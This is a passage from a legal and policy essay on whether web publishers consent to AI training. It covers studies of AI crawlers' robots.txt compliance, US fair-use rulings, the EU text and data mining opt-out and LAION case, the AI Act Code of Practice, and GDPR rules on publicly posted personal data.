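Crawlers that collect training data for the large American companies have mostly obeyed robots.txt when researchers tested them. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu et al., 2024 preprint) reports that seven crawlers respected the file on websites the researchers controlled: those of Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, and two of OpenAI's, including GPTBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but ignored it. Smaller operators' crawlers complied much less often. Of 23 third-party crawlers, 20 never requested the file, and only one both read and obeyed it.

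Larger studies have found more violations. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, by Cui, Zha and colleagues, examined rules for 18 AI bots in 582,281 robots.txt files and documented cases in which bots violated them. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Seiden and colleagues, showed that scrapers obey some robots.txt instructions and not others. Compliance fell across three versions of the file as the instructions became stricter. AI crawlers complied less than the tools that marketers use to analyse search rankings, but more than some search engines' crawlers. Some apparent violations may have come from impostors, since any program can identify itself as GPTBot.

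These studies measure visits to a server. A crawler that stays away has obeyed the file, but its operator may still train on a copy of the same page from Common Crawl, a data seller or another website. The studies also test only the older instruction to stay off a page. Lawenda lists experiments on which opt-out signals crawlers respect as future work, so it remains unclear whether developers act on "ai-train=no" when a site doesn't also tell crawlers to stay away.

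### Fetching a page because somebody asked

AI companies disagree more openly about whether robots.txt applies to grounding. OpenAI fetches pages at a user's request with ChatGPT-User, a program separate from GPTBot. It says in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these visits because a person starts them. Anthropic says that its bots respect robots.txt regardless of who prompted the visit.

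Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested whether AI services obey robots.txt between September and November 2026. They set up two websites, asked AI services questions about pages containing unguessable codes, and matched each answer to the visits in their server logs. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested it, and Chen and colleagues saw no request that they could attribute to xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. They conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour the file.

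The experiment's robots.txt file allowed every crawler, however, so no service was refused access. A company could in principle have checked a copy of the file that another of its crawlers had collected. The conclusion is probably right for OpenAI, given its documentation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Publishers might have no effective way to refuse xAI. Its fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser, so publishers had no name to list in robots.txt. It sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks.

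Other evidence comes from sites that did refuse AI bots. TollBit, which helps publishers charge these bots and so has an interest in the result, reported that about 15% of the AI page-fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached disallowed pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. ChatGPT-User was among the worst, reaching disallowed pages on nearly half of the sites that had excluded it. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your Robots.txt?* found that only 3 of 12 assistants obeyed a refusal, but it tested one site in one round, and its result for ChatGPT conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* had also found in 2024 that ChatGPT's built-in assistant read and obeyed robots.txt, although one logged visit did not fit. Behaviour may vary between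 products and has probably changed over time, so a publisher can't safely rely on a test from two years ago.

OpenAI's reasoning has some appeal. Nobody expects a person to read robots.txt before opening a page, and it seems odd that the rule should change when she asks a program to open it for her. But Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each keep the pages they fetch and use them to answer other people's questions. Answers could draw on an out-of-date copy for between half an hour and more than a day. A fetcher that reuses pages in this way looks less like one reader's browser and more like the crawlers for which Koster and others wrote the convention.

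The distinction puts publishers at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it obeys instructions to its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, but it has reserved the right to ignore instructions to the other program. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* points out that a site that blocks both loses its place in ChatGPT's search results with no assurance that OpenAI will obey the other block.

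### Pages that reach chatbots through search engines

A publisher can block every AI company by name and still find its pages in a chatbot's answers. To trace how this happens, Seiden and colleagues used 20 small websites that showed different details to each visiting program. For example, one crawler might be shown that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. When a chatbot was asked about Alice, the home town in its answer showed which crawler's copy it had used.

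The method worked for 18 chatbots. Six of them returned details that the websites had shown to what looked like ordinary browsers. Ten returned details shown only to the crawlers of the search engines Google, Bing or Brave, and several of those ten had no public connection with the search engine concerned. An owner who wants to keep pages out of such chatbots may therefore have to leave the search engines too. Szpunar was unwilling to infer consent from an open website because owners face this choice.

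Seiden and colleagues then changed robots.txt to exclude all crawlers. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning material from the sites, both after this change and in a separate test in which the researchers took the websites offline. They report that only Duck.ai, the assistant of the search engine DuckDuckGo, stopped in both cases. The crawlers had collected the pages while the sites still allowed it, so this does not prove that the other companies broke a rule. The researchers did not test websites that had excluded crawlers from the start, and they followed the blocked sites for only weeks. The experiment does show that a refusal can come too late to affect copies already in circulation.

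### What a missing or present signal is evidence of

A missing opt-out signal is weak evidence of permission, because many publishers who object do not use one. The artists in Liu et al.'s survey objected, but most had not used a signal. Other owners depend on a platform that writes their robots.txt file for them, or block crawlers in ways the file does not show.

Fear of losing readers is another reason publishers don't opt out. PPC Land reports that a study from the Rutgers and Wharton business schools found that blocking AI crawlers reduced news publishers' weekly traffic by about 7% within six weeks. A publisher who has read that figure may dislike training but still allow AI crawlers.

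A robots.txt file can mislead third parties about what a publisher has agreed to. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* compared large publishers' files in July 2026 with their known AI deals. *TIME* and *The Wall Street Journal* allowed OpenAI's crawlers, but both have licensing agreements with OpenAI, so another developer could not fairly infer that they give their work away. *El País* blocked Perplexity's crawler although its owner, PRISA Media, has a partnership with Perplexity. The contract may cover other titles or deliver articles by another route, so a block does not prove that a company has no licence.

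A refusal such as "ai-train=no" is still stronger evidence than silence, which has many more possible causes. The refusal shows that someone who controls the site's settings objects to training. That person may be an engineer at a shop platform rather than the merchant or the photographer whose pictures the merchant uses. This hardly matters for an implied licence, because a developer can't properly infer permission from a site that displays a refusal, whoever put it there. It matters more if someone uses the refusal as proof of the rightholder's decision.

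The best evidence that a site owner has decided whether to allow AI training is a change from the default setting. The Shoptet merchants who switched training on made a choice, and so did any Squarespace customer who opted out. Similarly, a publisher who has recently listed a dozen crawlers in robots.txt, admitting some and refusing others, gives developers better evidence of its wishes than one whose file has not changed since 2012.

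A company whose crawler never reads robots.txt would struggle to argue that it took the absence of a refusal there as permission, because it never checked for one.

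## Copying that the law allows without consent

A developer needs a licence only for copying that would otherwise infringe copyright. If an exception covers the copying, the developer does not have to show what the rightholder wanted, knew or signalled. The US Supreme Court applied this principle in a 1994 case against the rap group 2 Live Crew, which had released a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the music publisher refused permission. The Court held that the refusal did not weigh against the group, because if a use is fair, "no permission need be sought or granted".

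An exception is much more useful to an AI company than an implied licence. The company would have to prove an implied licence for each publisher, and a publisher could usually withdraw it by objecting. An exception covers millions of publishers at once, including people who have never heard of the company. The legislature decides whether it also covers those who object. The European Union's general exception for text and data mining lets copyright owners opt out, but American fair use does not.

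### Fair use and the source of the copies

American judges decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. Consent is not one of these factors, but it matters indirectly when judges ask how the copier obtained the work or whether the owner could have sold permission.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over a library of books that Anthropic had built by downloading more than seven million pirated copies and by buying printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, who had dismissed X's suit against Bright Data a year earlier, held that training the chatbot Claude on the books was fair use, noting that the authors did not allege that Claude had given its users copies of their works. He held that scanning the purchased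 books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the pirated library, which Anthropic had meant to keep permanently whether or not it trained on every book. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, with final court approval in July 2026, and had to destroy the pirated files.

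Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same California court. Meta had also taken books from pirate sites, but Chhabria judged the downloading in light of its purpose, training Meta's Llama models, rather than as a separate wrong. Meta won against the thirteen authors, largely because they had offered too little evidence of harm. Chhabria warned that other authors might do better by showing that a model could flood the market with competing works. Alsup had dismissed a similar worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books.

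The authors argued that unlicensed training deprived them of the fees that developers would otherwise pay for permission, but both judges refused to count that loss. Every fair use deprives an owner of a possible fee, so if the missing fee counted as harm, an owner could defeat the defence just by offering to sell a licence.

Neither case concerned pages that their authors had posted on the open web. Obtaining such pages would be easier to defend than obtaining a pirated library like Anthropic's, because an author's server sends them to anyone who requests them. Open publication can therefore help a fair use defence without amounting to consent. It doesn't help with pirated collections such as Books3, because the authors did not put their books there. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report said that knowingly training on pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use but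 not settle the question by itself.

A refusal has a less clear role in the fair use analysis. Alsup's reasons for allowing Anthropic to train on purchased books did not depend on whether the authors would have agreed, and a page that blocks GPTBot is still lawfully published. A publisher could argue that a company acted in bad faith by ignoring its robots.txt file, but judges disagree about whether good faith matters to fair use.

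### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* and the market for permission

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training was more receptive to the argument about lost licence fees. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, was building a rival service to answer lawyers' questions with passages from court decisions. After Thomson Reuters declined to license Westlaw's material to a competitor, ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages that the contractor's staff had graded for relevance. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes.

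Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, at first declined to decide fair use in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence without a trial. He changed his mind in Bibas (2025), *Memorandum Opinion*, and ruled for Thomson Reuters. On market harm, he wrote that the effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough". Sag (2025), *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, quotes and criticises this passage.

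The Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system "was not a generative AI". The system produced no new text and only returned passages from court decisions, which nobody owns.

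ROSS argued that its use differed from Westlaw's because its customers never saw a headnote. The court accepted that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026), but it focused on the finished product. Westlaw uses headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and so did ROSS. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court also pointed out that ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million court decisions that were free to use. Using headnotes was quicker, but the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying".

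Accounts of the ruling differ on how much the licensing market mattered. Mills reports that the court found a "rapidly developing" market for headnotes as training text. Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on them, and the court thought the market could exist even without licences to outsiders. Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. But Brinsa attributes the finding of market harm to ROSS's attempt to replace Westlaw.

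Mills's conclusion is too broad. At the start of the opinion, Montgomery-Reeves summarises the court's reasons, which are that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" by using them for a very similar purpose. The summary doesn't mention licensing. ROSS had advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. With that evidence, Thomson Reuters could probably have shown market harm even if nobody had wanted to buy headnotes for training. The passage on licensing still matters because Alsup and Chhabria had rejected the same kind of harm outright.

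If other courts accept that kind of harm, consent will matter more to fair use than it did in the California cases. Each deal in which a developer pays a publisher for training rights will be evidence that permission can be bought, making it harder for other developers to justify copying similar work without paying. The Eleventh Circuit treated Newstex's payments to other publishers in much the same way in *MidlevelU*. The Copyright Office likewise expected unlicensed training to be harder to defend as fair use where developers can readily buy licences. News companies that already have such deals would benefit most. A blogger who has never sold anything would have to prove that a market exists for posts like hers.

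Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Before the decision, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that ROSS competed with the copyright owner more directly than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do, but had copied less creative material. A chatbot developer would therefore have a stronger argument than ROSS on competition but a weaker one on the creativity of the material it copied. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test the reasoning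 almost immediately.

ROSS's treatment of refusals also counted slightly against it. According to a footnote that Brinsa describes, ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. An employee also used a student account while hiding who he worked for. The court said that, if good faith matters to fair use, this conduct weighed against ROSS. A developer that disguises its crawler to get past a publisher's block might face the same criticism.

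### The European mining exception

EU law allows some copying when the rightholder has not objected. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive requires every member state to let people copy "lawfully accessible" works for text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone may use the exception, including for profit, and may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means" for content publicly available online.

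According to the directive's preamble, lawful access includes access to content that is freely available online, so an open web page meets the first condition. This is true even if the publisher does not know that mining exists, and the developer need not infer anything from the publisher's conduct.

The blogger who stopped posting in 2009 gave no implied licence to train, because she could not have known about training and did nothing to invite it. But if a German company copied her blog for text and data mining in 2022, Article 4 of the directive allowed the copying because she had not reserved her rights, even if she had never heard of the directive. The exception is a weaker answer to complaints about earlier crawls, because member states had until June 2021 to put it into law.

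| | Implied licence | Article 4 exception |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the permission | The rightholder's conduct | A statute |
| Rightholder's knowledge of the use | Usually matters | Doesn't matter |
| Effect of silence | Evidence, which may be weak | Leaves the exception in place |
| Permitted uses | Whatever the conduct invited | Copying for text and data mining |
| Effective refusal | Any objection that shows permission is lacking | An express reservation in an appropriate form |

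The Article 4 exception applies even to a rightholder who everyone knows is opposed to mining, if she has not made a valid reservation. It is therefore misleading to describe Article 4 as a system of presumed consent, as people sometimes do. A sentence at the foot of an article saying "please don't train AI on this" would defeat a claim of implied licence, since nobody could read it as agreement, but it may have no effect under Article 4 if a court decides that it takes the wrong form.

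After *Soulier and Doke*, EU law can still allow mining when publishers are silent, because the Court of Justice left it to legislation to excuse a copier from obtaining authors' consent, and Article 4 is legislation of that kind. It lets mining go ahead without publishers' agreement, rather than treating their silence as agreement, and gives them a way to stop it.

European publishers have to act first, but a valid reservation removes the exception, and the developer then needs a licence for the same copying. In the United States, an owner's refusal leaves the developer's fair use defence intact.

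Article 3 of the EU directive contains a separate exception that lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries mine works for scientific research. Rightholders cannot opt out of it. The court in the best-known European case about AI training data relied mainly on this exception.

### A photographer against LAION

LAION, a German non-profit, assembled a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, which AI developers have used to train image generators. To build it, LAION downloaded pictures from the web and used software to check whether each one matched its caption. The published dataset contains links and descriptions, not the pictures. One of the downloaded pictures was by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke and came from the website of an agency that sold his work. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*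 explains that the agency's terms forbade the use of "automated programs" to download material. Kneschke argued that this term reserved his rights.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024 because LAION could rely on the research exception. The judges still discussed the agency's sentence, and LexisNexis' *First EU ruling* (2024) reports their view that a reservation in ordinary language may be enough. They reasoned that companies legally allowed to build software that understands text can be expected to use such software to find objections. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) describes the judgment as the first German decision on the scope of the opt-out in AI training.

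On 10 December 2025 Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal but took the opposite view of his reservation from the lower court. *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules* (Westphal and Preiss, 2025) reports that the judges held the reservation invalid because it was not machine-readable. They considered the technology of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture, and were not persuaded that software of that time could have recognised the sentence as a reservation.

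The date matters a great deal because language models in 2026 can read a page of terms and report whether it forbids mining. A company that sells such a model would have trouble arguing that its software can't understand a plain English or German sentence. But developers still face other difficulties. A crawler that fetches one photograph has no particular reason to fetch the site's terms, which may be several clicks away, and a ban on "automated programs" does not obviously cover mining. A rule that depends on the state of technology also creates uncertainty for publishers, because the same sentence could have no effect when one crawler visits and be effective when another visits three years later, and nobody could be sure when the change happened.

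The photographer appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reports. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the decision date. The judges may not settle the argument about ordinary language. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the appeal court treated LAION as a non-commercial research association entitled to the "broad and unrestricted" research exception. If the Federal Court agrees, Kneschke loses whether or not his reservation was valid. The Federal Court could also refer questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice.

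One problem with the research exception is that a non-profit may use it to collect works that their owners have reserved, then publish a dataset for companies to use. The exception does not cover those companies. If the dataset holds links to pictures, a company has to download the pictures again. It needs its own legal basis for those copies and will normally have to respect any reservation it finds. Owners have less protection when the dataset holds text, because a company can download the articles from the archive without visiting the publisher's site.

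### Blocking some crawlers but not others

In the Netherlands, DPG Media and other news publishers sued HowardsHome, a media-monitoring company, which relied on the text and data mining exception. The publishers replied that they had reserved their rights in robots.txt, but their files excluded only particular AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and not HowardsHome. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that this did not reserve their rights against HowardsHome.

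This gives a firmer answer in Europe about the magazine that blocks one AI crawler. The editors' reasons for leaving the other crawlers alone would matter for an implied licence, but they hardly matter under the Dutch court's approach, because a reservation has to be express and a block on GPTBot does not expressly reserve rights against any other company. Lawenda's figures suggest that many sites block some AI crawlers but not others.

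The approach is open to criticism because Article 4 refers to reserving a use, not excluding a user. A publisher that blocks ten AI crawlers evidently objects to AI mining, and it can't name a crawler it has never heard of. However, the publisher could have written a general rule, either by excluding all crawlers and then admitting the ones it wanted, or by adding a signal that refuses mining by anyone. With the first option, a small site may lose visits from useful services it forgot to list. The second is now quite practical, although few publishers had such a signal available when the Dutch dispute arose.

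In HowardsHome, the Dutch court would not infer a general refusal from a robots.txt file that was only partly closed, just as American courts would not infer permission from an open one when Meltwater asked them to. Publishers in Europe bear the risk of ambiguity because the statute permits the copying unless they object.

### Differences between national laws

Member states implement the directive through national legislation, and not all of them copied Article 4 word for word. The directive mentions machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate reservation. Under German law, a reservation for a work available online is effective only if it is machine-readable. Dutch law, like the directive, mentions machine-readable means only as an example. French rules go further in the rightholder's favour. An author may object by any means, without giving reasons, and for online works may do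 so in a website's terms of use.

The agency's sentence in the LAION case might therefore have been valid in France although it failed in Hamburg. A crawler that collects pages across the EU would have to follow the strictest national rule or work out which country's law governs each copy. National judges must interpret their statutes in line with the directive as far as they can, but the directive is unclear. Its preamble states that only machine-readable means are appropriate for online content, but gives as an example a website's terms and conditions, which lawyers write for people to read. The passage makes sense if the terms must also exist in a form that software can process, or if software that understands ordinary language makes every web page machine-readable.

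A publisher is safest using several methods at once, such as robots.txt, a signal that names text and data mining, and a sentence in the site's terms. This is easy for a newspaper, but it would be harder for the artists who told Liu and colleagues that they could not edit their own robots.txt files, and for anyone whose work appears mainly on other people's sites.

### Whether a platform can make the reservation

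Article 4 refers to works that "their rightholders" have reserved, but on the web, someone other than the rightholder often controls the settings. Lawenda found that most of the visible Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from vendors' default settings, so a developer might argue that many of those opt-outs are invalid.

One could argue that a shop platform such as Shoptet owns no copyright in its merchants' product descriptions, and that a merchant who never opened the settings page did not reserve anything, expressly or otherwise. On this view, saying that the merchant adopted the platform's choice by leaving it unchanged infers a decision from silence, and publishers object to the same inference when developers use it to find consent.

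Merchants can reasonably reply that the law generally lets people act through others, and that a business that hires a company to run its website usually leaves technical settings to that company. The merchant can also approve the refusal afterwards. A crawler that finds "ai-train=no" cannot tell whether a merchant, an employee or a vendor put it there. If developers could ignore any signal whose author they doubted, no machine-readable reservation would be reliable.

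The reply works best for text the merchant wrote. Photographs on the same page may belong to a manufacturer that wants them copied as widely as possible, or to a photographer who has never dealt with the platform. In the 2024 LAION judgment, the Hamburg judges were willing to let Kneschke rely on the agency's words because the agency's rights derived from his. A hosting company typically has a much narrower licence to store and display the work. No European court appears to have ruled on a default setting.

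Courts would do better to treat a platform's reservation as valid when a developer is deciding what to copy, and to let a rightholder who wants mining override it. A developer that wrongly ignores a reservation takes away the only protection that Article 4 gives the rightholder, while one that follows a mistaken reservation misses some text that it can often obtain by asking. The weakness of this approach is that if every large platform reserved rights by default, a handful of companies could largely shut down an exception that the legislators meant to be generally available.

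### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The directive sets out when copying is lawful, and the EU's AI Act adds a duty for developers to show how they look for reservations. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how they identify and respect reservations under Article 4 of the directive, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training.

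The AI Act's reference to Article 4 suggests that lawmakers thought training could fall within the mining exception. The Act's preamble also says that any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply, wherever it trained the model. Copyright law normally applies only to copying within a country's own territory, so a company that trained in California might have to adopt a policy on reservations without owing a European publisher any damages for the copying. The Commission, not the rightholder, enforces the duty to have this policy.

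A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet the duty. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They must also respect other machine-readable reservations that either come from a recognised standards process or are technically workable and widely used by rightholders. They agree not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers, to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites, and to give rightholders a contact for complaints. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

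Robots.txt has a role in Europe that its designers did not give it, because following the file is part of how signatories of the Code comply with a statutory duty.

The Code also touches on the problem that led Szpunar to reject implied consent to chatbots' use of news articles. It encourages signatories that run search engines to ensure that a reservation against training does not directly harm a publisher's place in search results. The Code only encourages this, so a publisher that fears losing search traffic may still hesitate to use the opt-out on which the whole system depends.

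In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on which reservation protocols developers should recognise, and it plans to publish a list of generally agreed ones. The list would tell small publishers which signal to use and make it harder for developers to claim they didn't know about it. Its value to individual creators will depend on whether it includes signals embedded in an image or document, since these are the only ones a photographer can attach before a magazine publishes her picture. A risk is that courts could come to treat any signal missing from the list as invalid, although the Code says that rightholders may still reserve their rights in any appropriate manner.

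### Szpunar on whether training is mining

The discussion of Article 4 so far assumes that training a generative model counts as text and data mining. The Hungarian court raised this question in *Like Company v Google*, but Advocate General Szpunar considered it hypothetical. One reason was the lack of evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Another, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, was that he thought training was not an "online use" of press publications, the only kind of use that the press publishers' right covers.

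Szpunar discussed training anyway, for completeness. He thought that copying for training involves the right of reproduction, so developers need a legal basis for it, which the mining exception generally supplies. The exception must also pass the "three-step test", an international standard that limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice rightholders. He thought the test did not require a narrower reading of the exception. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he still held that developers must have lawful access, which rules out plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries.

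One argument for his reading is that the directive's definition covers "any" automated technique for analysing text to find patterns, and training adjusts a model's parameters to fit patterns in text. Another is the AI Act's reference to Article 4. Neither argument is conclusive. The lawyer Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober argued in a 2024 study that the legislators of 2019 had in mind software that extracts information about works, such as trends in medical papers. They argued that a generative model also takes in the authors' expression and uses it to produce competing text and images.

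In GEMA's suit against OpenAI, the Munich court in effect accepted part of this criticism by distinguishing between assembling training data and memorising lyrics in the model. This compromise fits the purpose of the exception fairly well, because storing a song is different from extracting information about it. But developers often cannot tell in advance which works a model will memorise.

The normal exploitation step of the test raises the same issue as *Ross*. When few developers paid for training data, free mining took no established income from authors. Now that some publishers sell training licences, a rightholder can argue that an exception for commercial training conflicts with an ordinary way to earn money from a work. A defender of Szpunar's view can answer that the opt-out preserves the market, because a publisher who wants to sell licences can reserve its rights first. That answer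 is persuasive for a newspaper with technical staff, but much less so for an illustrator whose pictures sit on servers she doesn't control, or for anyone whose reservation fails because it was written for people rather than machines.

Before Szpunar gave his opinion, the European Copyright Society had called the Hungarian reference "factually murky". Szpunar was cautious about this part of his opinion, writing that on hypothetical matters he would sometimes express "a provisional view only", which he might refine in later cases. If the judges follow his advice, they will decide the dispute about Gemini's answers and make no binding ruling on training. National courts would then have to keep deciding for themselves whether Article 4 covers training, unless one of them sends the Court a case in which the developer demonstrably trained on the claimant's work.

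## Publicly posted personal data

Copyright protects the author of a post, but the post may be about somebody else. Suppose a blogger writes about a named friend's recovery from alcoholism and expressly allows AI training in robots.txt. The blogger has licensed the copying, but the friend, who owns no copyright in the post, may still have a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, regardless of who wrote it.

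The friend also keeps this claim if the developer relies on a copyright exception, because the directive that created the EU's text and data mining exception leaves the GDPR in force. A developer therefore needs one justification for copying a page and another for using the personal data on it.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, for example, two companies litigated over public profiles, and the people described in them were not parties. Some states protect particular kinds of data, such as face scans in Illinois. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta has asked a federal judge there to dismiss a proposed class action over training AI on Facebook and Instagram users' facial data. Meta argues, among other things, that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their photos. Most people whose data ends up in a large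 training set would have the same difficulty proving it.

### Why silence is not consent

Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases, such as consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The regulation's preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as forms of consent.

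Posting something publicly is a clear affirmative action, but it shows only that the author wants people to read the post. If a blogger writes about a friend, the friend has taken no such action. Consent is specific if it relates to a stated purpose, and informed if the person knows at least who will use the data and why. Someone who joined a forum discussion in 2015 did not know that an AI company would later train a model on it.

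Under the GDPR, a person does not consent by doing nothing, even if they are well informed. Copyright law is more flexible, because under *Soulier and Doke* a properly informed author may be able to consent by staying silent.

People can also withdraw their consent at any time. This makes consent an awkward basis for training, since a developer can't easily remove one person's data from a finished model.

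### Legitimate interests

AI developers usually rely on a different basis, called legitimate interests, which does not require consent. At the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explained how this basis applies to AI in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer has to pass a test with three steps:

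1. It must pursue an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot can qualify.
2. It must need the personal data for that purpose. If a model trained without personal data would work just as well, the developer fails this step.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

At the first step, regulators may consider whether an interest is lawful, and the Board gives the violation of intellectual property rights as an example in a footnote. A developer that ignores a valid copyright reservation under Article 4 might therefore also weaken its position under the GDPR.

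The third step depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect, which the GDPR's preamble ties to the time and context in which the data was collected. The Board tells regulators to consider whether the data was public, what kind of service it came from, which privacy settings the service offered, and whether the person had any relationship with the developer. It also tells them to ask whether people "are actually aware that their personal data is online at all", which the blogger's friend may not be.

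Public availability is thus only one of several factors. A developer also cannot rely on mentioning training in its privacy policy alone, because the Board thinks that such a notice does not by itself make people expect their data to be used for training.

The EDPB did not decide whether training on scraped web pages passes the test, and left regulators to judge each case. It warned that scraping can affect people significantly because it collects large amounts of data indiscriminately. It also suggested safeguards that could tip the balance in a developer's favour, such as offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts, waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and using it, and skipping websites that object through robots.txt or ai.txt. A website's objection can therefore help people mentioned on its pages, even though they did not write the robots.txt or ai.txt file.

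### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010) that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. On her theory, the public availability of information does not by itself make every use of it acceptable. A patient, for example, tells a doctor about an illness on the understanding that the doctor may consult a specialist but may not tell the patient's employer. If the employer finds out, the information has moved in a way that breaks the norms of medicine.

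Nissenbaum describes a movement of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A new practice that changes one of these may breach existing norms. She treats a breach as a reason for suspicion but not final proof of wrongdoing, because the new practice may serve people and the purposes of the setting better than the old one.

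A woman might describe a miscarriage on an open support forum. Anyone can read her post, but she wrote it for people in a similar situation, who will probably reply with sympathy or advice. A developer that trains on the post changes who receives her story and the terms on which it is shared. If the model memorises the story, it may also reproduce it for strangers who were not looking for support. On Nissenbaum's view, the woman can object to this without claiming that her post was secret.

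One objection to relying on online norms is that they are unsettled. Forum members disagree about who may quote them, and few people had any view about AI training before chatbots became popular. Norms also change with practice, so a company that scraped for long enough might create a norm that excuses its scraping. Implied licences based on custom have the same problem.

Nissenbaum replied in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that people use the internet for medicine, friendship, shopping and politics, which already have norms, so it is not a separate setting without rules. This reply works well for the support forum but is less helpful for a joke on a social network, which the author may have addressed to friends, strangers and future employers at once. Her theory identifies some uses that most people would find wrong, but a court can't determine from it alone what the average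 user of such a network expected.

### Sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public"

The GDPR has a stricter rule for sensitive data, which includes information about a person's health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company may not use such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

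This exception covers only data that the person made public, not everything on the open web. The EDPB quotes an earlier report in which its ChatGPT taskforce said that public accessibility alone does not show that the person made the data public. Somebody else may have published it, such as a newspaper reporting a politician's illness or a former partner posting about a person's sexuality.

Even a person's own post may not be enough. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU said the person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public. On a social network, this depends on whether the user knowingly chose a setting that opened the post to everyone. Like the merchant who never opened Shoptet's settings page, a user who never changed a default of "public" has not made that choice.

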